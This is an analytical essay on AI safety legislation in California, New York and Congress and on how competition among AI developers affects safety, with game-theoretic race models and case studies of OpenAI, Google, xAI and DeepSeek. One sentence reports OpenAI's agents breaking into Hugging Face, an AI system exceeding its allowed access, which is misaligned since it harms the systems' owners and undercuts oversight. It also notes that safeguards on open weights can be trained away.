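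Much of this would have been familiar to the leading developers, which were already publishing safety frameworks and reports on new models. The incident deadlines went further than most company policies, and SB 53's whistleblower protections resemble what the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for in 2024. Lawmakers could draw on several companies' documents and on the promises made at the Seoul summit, so Anthropic's policy was one of many sources.

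SB 53 requires a company to keep the promises in its own framework but sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so a developer with a weak framework has only weak promises to keep. Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. SB 53 did not prevent this because the promise was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document separate from the one the company wrote to comply with the law. Even the maximum fine is no more than 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue, which is unlikely to outweigh the profit from an early launch.

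### Who supported what

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have gone further. In 2024 legislators weakened it, partly at Anthropic's request, for example by removing the state's power to seek penalties for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Elon Musk supported it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

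Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to accept compliance with the European Code, or with a federal agreement, in place of California's requirements. Meta had set up a fund to support Californian candidates who favoured light regulation of AI. Both companies spoke well of the law after he signed it. Anthropic's endorsement is the best evidence for its influence on legislation, because it came before the outcome was decided and undercut the claim that a leading developer could not operate under the bill.

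In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic helped pass the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The New York claim needs qualifying, because Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticised the RAISE Act as too broad and a risk to smaller companies when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the milder version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, which closely followed California's law. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors.

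OpenAI announced that it would sign the European Code ten days before Anthropic did. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the AI Act.

### From transparency to testing

In the June essay, Amodei explains why Anthropic had asked only for transparency until then. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Disclosure would provide the evidence for better laws later. He thought the time for those laws had come with Mythos Preview, whose skill at hacking had shown that AI models were now "tools of global and national strategic consequence".

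Amodei proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which must pass inspection before carrying passengers. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He added that AI might later resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

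In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals the company had been advocating since June. But the bill was weaker than Amodei's essay on two central points.

| | June essay | October draft | November essay |
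|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and vouch for their own qualifications | Government agencies, or outside organisations they license |
| Who can block a model, and when | The government, if testing points to an unacceptable risk | A federal court, for 45 days, if there is an imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The government, if the risk is unacceptable; this covers training and internal use as well as release |

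*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains why safety advocates were angry about the draft bill. Developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, giving evaluators a reason to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audit. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm of blocking it, but not the harm of leaving it on sale. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models. The draft would also have overridden the three state laws that Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass, and prevented state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on security and automated AI research.

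*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic soon promised changes, and that its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Amodei's November essay restored licensed testers and a direct government power to block models. The critics therefore probably influenced Anthropic in this case, much as customers and staff are supposed to influence its rivals.

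The November essay sets out five principles for a federal law:

- Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test it.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit, such as a waiting period before a new model can help to build its successors, would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
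- The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei would combine these rules with tighter controls on chip sales to China, so that slowing American companies would not let Chinese ones catch up.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed any of this. Its most developed proposal began in June as a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.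 In July the sponsors introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act, which, unlike Anthropic's draft, sets licensing requirements for evaluators.

Senators were negotiating a separate bill in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models.

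Rivals have supported parts of Amodei's programme. OpenAI has backed the House bill on embedded evaluators and asked for shared limits on AI's capabilities. Google, Meta and SpaceX have signed the voluntary White House Accord, a much smaller commitment than supporting a law. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as "chilly".

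Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate on safety, because they had seen the consequences of inaction.

### Would the rules shut out smaller rivals?

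Established companies sometimes welcome regulation because they can afford to comply and their smaller competitors cannot. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of damaging start-ups through a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

The reply is a good one for current laws. Suppose that writing and maintaining the required documents takes ten specialists who cost $400,000 each. That $4 million would be a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million, but less than 1 per cent for a company just over California's revenue threshold. SB 53 exempts the start-up from most of this work. The start-up would also need to be unusually well funded to reach the law's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That would take about 70 million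 chip-hours on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour.

Europe's computing threshold is ten times lower, so reaching it costs about $14 million, and there is no revenue test to protect small companies. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic's October draft used the same threshold as Europe but added a $500 million revenue test.

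A revenue test that protects start-ups can also exempt a dangerous developer. Safe Superintelligence, which still had no product on sale in late August, is probably exempt from SB 53's main duties.

The objection is stronger against the rules Amodei wants next. A start-up with enough money for one year would spend a sixth of it during a 60-day wait for permission to release its first model. Security rules could also make it impossible to publish a powerful model's weights, which would hurt companies that compete with Anthropic by giving their models away. Congress could exempt small developers from the wait, but exempting them from the security rules would give up much of the protection.

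Anthropic's leaked draft suggests a different form of self-interest. Its revenue test would have spared small competitors, while its limits on the government's power to block models would have protected large developers, including Anthropic. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had given it reason for that fear.

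### Did the companies bring the race on themselves?

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in early 2026 that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. He argued that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. He called Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety.

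Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Anthropic helped remove one of SB 1047's stronger provisions, but two years later Amodei asked for a power to block models before they do harm.

Amodei's June essay contains a reply, although he does not address it to Tegmark. He argues that few policymakers would have listened earlier, because AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology, and that premature rules might have missed the real dangers. The second point is fair about detailed technical standards but less convincing about incident reports or outside audits, which do not require knowing the exact danger in advance. Anthropic also publicly urged governments in October 2024 to act within 18 months, so it was not simply resisting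 regulation.

Tegmark's claim about what would have happened is harder to support. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite opposition from three of the largest companies, and their support might have persuaded Newsom to sign it. But company support might not have been enough in Congress, which has tried and failed for years to pass a national privacy law, even though ordinary voters find privacy much easier to understand than AI risk.

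## How an extra competitor can speed up a race and lower standards

A company that joins an industry to improve it also adds to the competition. If existing companies respond by hurrying, the harm could outweigh anything they learn from the newcomer's example. Researchers have modeled this danger since 2013, and OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek all provide evidence about it.

### A model of the race

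Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has five rules:

- Each team has a capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum called µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
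- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that µ and e are both 1, and that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Two teams have each chosen a safety level of 0.5. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. A win is worth 0.5 to it, because its AI works half the time, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

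With five teams, the same cut still adds one percentage point to a team's chance of winning. But each team now wins only a fifth of the time on average, so the extra danger lowers its expected payoff by just 0.002. All five therefore keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more.

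The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster under other conditions:

| What the teams know | µ | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only their own capability | 5 | 0.5 | 3% | 1% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but the danger also depends on enmity, which is how much each team minds losing. Two teams with half the maximum enmity take no risks. In the last line of the table, extra teams make the race less dangerous. Skill matters far more than cutting corners in that case, so only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

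Some of the model's assumptions are extreme. One is that the tiniest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the team that is behind win sometimes, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads decide them. Small leads do not decide chatbot sales, since several companies earn billions from them at once, but they might decide a race to superintelligence. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone had won. Finally, teams in the model cannot wait to see what happens to their rivals. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make companies release AI too early, but can also make them hold back to learn from a competitor's experience.

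### If the newcomer is more careful

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so in their model a new team is as willing to cut corners as the others. They do not consider a newcomer that always takes complete precautions, but their method can be extended to include one. The table below starts with two ordinary teams that do not know any team's exact capability, including their own, and then adds a third team. Both µ and e are set to 1.

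| Third team | Its chance of winning | Safety level of the other two | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 50% |
| Ordinary | 33% | 0.33 | 67% |
| Fully careful, equally capable | 4% | 0.48 | 50% |
| Fully careful, capability 0.5 higher on average | 23% | 0.38 | 47% |
| Fully careful, capability 1 higher on average | 60% | 0.27 | 29% |

A careful newcomer with no advantage hardly affects the danger, because it almost never wins. With a moderate advantage it wins nearly a quarter of the time, but the other teams cut their precautions to keep up, which removes most of the benefit. It needs a very large advantage to make the race much safer. This supports Amodei's view that a careful company should be in front, but not his view that rivals will then copy its care, because rivals become less careful as the newcomer gets stronger. A newcomer that relaxes its own precautions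 under pressure starts to resemble the ordinary third team, whose entry raises the danger to 67 per cent.

A more recent model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), is more favorable to Amodei's theory. In it, companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding companies still increases both speed and danger. With enough companies, each keeps racing even when it expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a disaster would hurt it whether or not it took part.

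But if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work. The economists also find that a cautious government project could sometimes make the race safer by joining it. A government project has no investors to satisfy, so rivals might trust its promises more than those of Anthropic, whose safety policy makes its main promises about delays depend on what competitors do.

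### A race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 people completed an online game in which pairs of players ran competing technology companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

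The player in front at the end won a 100-point prize, but could then lose everything. The chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. In the 60 per cent group, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

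Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those with 60 per cent, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The published results are inconsistent about the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later. A chart caption reports less unsafe play in that group than in the others, but the discussion and regressions indicate more.

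The clearest finding came from unplanned analyses. The odds of an unsafe choice roughly doubled if the opponent had just made one. This suggests that recklessness can spread between competitors who do not particularly enjoy risk. Players were also more likely to switch to safe development after the opponent had played safe, as a race to the top would require.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one version of the fullest analysis, players who had fallen behind were more likely to take risks, but only after a round in which both players had played safe, and the result was barely statistically significant. In another version, it was far from significant. A simpler analysis showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

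Every player had exactly one opponent, so the experiment could not show what an extra competitor does. The danger also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had AI models play the same game in groups of up to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern varied between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score, so their play is a poor guide to how companies behave.

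### The safer alternative to Google

OpenAI's founders thought an extra competitor would make AI safer. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Both messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and by the company itself.

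According to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), Musk testified in court in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk was bitter about losing a power struggle, and Musk now runs a competing company. But the emails, written years before the dispute, confirm that both men wanted an alternative to Google.

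OpenAI was soon racing against DeepMind. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped the new lab would enter the field "as a neutral group". On launch day in December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should do whatever it took to hire the best people.

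OpenAI's 2018 charter includes a way out of such a race. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that the company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Armstrong and colleagues likewise recommend that teams merge. So far, OpenAI has continued to compete with all other developers.

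### What ChatGPT did to Google

Google had shown its conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it widely, partly because it could be inaccurate or offensive. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google's management declared a "code red". It also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms, according to a *New York Times* report cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). In a company presentation, Google said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI. In early February, Fortune (2023) reported on a memo telling one of Google's AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT.

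Google responded by opening Bard to the public in March 2023. One employee who tested it beforehand called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its scuba-diving advice could kill someone, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Two Google reviewers tried to stop the launch, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*.

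This evidence of influence is stronger than the evidence for most of Anthropic's safety practices. It includes Google's own documents from the time, which cover both how quickly the company released AI and how carefully it checked the AI before release. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had wanted Google to react this way. When Microsoft launched its own chatbot in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

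ChatGPT was not the only cause of the hurry, though. The same *New York Times* article reports that Microsoft employees had raised similar worries about a planned chatbot ten months before Google's reviewers did, well before ChatGPT came out. Google also kept some of its caution. It called Bard an experiment and at first opened it only to people on a waiting list in two countries. Several technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, cut their responsible-AI teams in early 2023, but Fortune (2023) notes that they did so during much wider layoffs, so competition may not have been the reason.

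Even so, a lab founded as a safer alternative to Google led Google to release AI sooner and check it less.

### Has Anthropic sped up the field?

Critics make a similar charge against Anthropic, starting with its founders' earlier work at OpenAI. Dario Amodei helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 there. In January 2020, he and three other future founders of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, co-wrote "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". The paper showed that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power, which gave every lab a reason to spend more. This criticism of the founders is fair, but it does not show that starting another company made things worse, because they did that work at OpenAI.

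Most of the evidence about Anthropic concerns its products. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. OpenAI released a similar agent in January 2025, but the press had reported almost a year earlier that OpenAI was working on one. Anthropic's influence is clearer with Claude Code, a programming agent that runs in a plain text window. Anthropic previewed it in February 2025, and OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google in June. Claude Code also made a great deal of money, which showed competitors and investors that coding agents were worth building.

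Anthropic replies that its position is a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming anyway, it argues, careful developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to less careful ones. Altman's 2015 email used the same reasoning about Google. Musk has said that he started xAI as an alternative to OpenAI and Google, and Safe Superintelligence's founders also thought that the existing labs were taking the wrong approach. Each may have been right about its predecessors, but any founder who distrusts the current leaders can make this argument, and each one who acts on it adds a competitor. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent, even though no team wishes harm.

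Anthropic's reply depends on the claims that less careful companies would take its place and that AI would have advanced about as fast without it. The Pentagon dispute supports the first claim, since OpenAI and xAI took over most of Claude's classified work within months, under looser terms. On the second, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview at hacking within weeks, so OpenAI was probably not far behind. But OpenAI might have been further behind without years of competition from Anthropic, and release dates can't show whether it would have been.

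Other evidence could:

- **Rivals' internal records.** Planning documents that brought forward a training run or a release because of Anthropic would support the critics, as Google's documents do in the case of ChatGPT. Lawsuits sometimes bring such records to light, and embedded evaluators could look for them.
- **Where the money would have gone.** If Anthropic's investors would otherwise have backed OpenAI or Google, Anthropic has added less to the industry's total speed than if it drew in new money. Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, had no leading model of its own, so some of the money was probably new.
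- **What rivals do when Anthropic slows down.** Anthropic has postponed its next large training run to January 2027. If competitors relax their own schedules, its pace was putting pressure on them. If they keep to their plans, that pressure was probably weak, although six weeks may be too short to tell.

For now, the dates suggest that Anthropic made coding agents spread sooner, perhaps by some months. Coding agents matter more than most products because AI companies use them to build better AI. Nobody has yet convincingly estimated how much Anthropic has sped up AI development as a whole.

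### xAI and the limits of permissiveness

xAI launched its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023 and advertised that it would answer questions other chatbots refused. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without the kind of safety report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually published with a major model. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic objected publicly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". xAI published a report the following month. Google had also been weeks late with its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, so the established companies did not always meet the standard themselves. But they treated it as a norm, and xAI gave way at least on paper.

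They were less firm about content. From August 2024, Grok could make realistic pictures of politicians and celebrities. OpenAI relaxed its own ban on images of public figures in March 2025, saying that blanket refusals had been too cautious. It did not mention Grok, and by then the new American administration was also urging technology companies to restrict less.

In July 2025 xAI added a flirtatious animated companion that would undress. In an August interview, Altman cited not putting a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT as an example of OpenAI passing up growth for the public's sake. In October he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. xAI may have made that decision easier, but OpenAI had been publicly considering the idea since May 2024. OpenAI then postponed the feature, and in March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

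Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's Grok to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which they posted on Musk's social network, X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations. xAI first limited image editing to paying customers and then restricted edits that undressed real people. No leading competitor followed xAI in allowing such edits. The scandal gave regulators a reason to enforce existing limits more strictly, which probably strengthened the norm against sexualising images of real people.

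### DeepSeek, prices and open weights

DeepSeek changed its competitors' behaviour more than xAI did, starting in China. In May 2024 it offered its V2 model at a very low price. Within about three weeks, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had all cut their prices. Alibaba lowered the price of one model by 97 per cent, and Baidu made two models free. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that summer that he had not meant to start a price war.

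American companies reacted less to DeepSeek's prices. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. Eleven days later OpenAI launched o3-mini at $4.40, but it had announced that model in December. OpenAI had also already cut the price of a million output tokens from its main model from $60 in March 2023 to $10 by August 2024. Anthropic kept the price of its mid-range model, Sonnet, at $15 throughout 2025.

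DeepSeek's R1 affected the pace of releases. On 27 January, as DeepSeek's app topped the American download charts and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later he credited R1 for OpenAI's decision to show users more of its models' reasoning.

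DeepSeek had also published R1's weights. Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, but that not all his colleagues agreed. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Baidu, which had long defended keeping its models closed, had published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June.

Other companies had decided independently of DeepSeek whether to release their models' weights. Meta had been releasing the weights of its Llama models since 2023, and Google had released its smaller Gemma models from early 2024. Meta later kept the weights of Muse Spark, its main new model of April 2026, private. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still keep their strongest models closed. DeepSeek therefore helped make it normal for a large developer to give away a good model, but not its best one.

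A developer cannot recall published weights, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards with further training. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to train a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that the copy still fell below the high-risk threshold in its safety framework. OpenAI was following a less cautious newcomer, DeepSeek, into open release, but DeepSeek had published no such test with R1.
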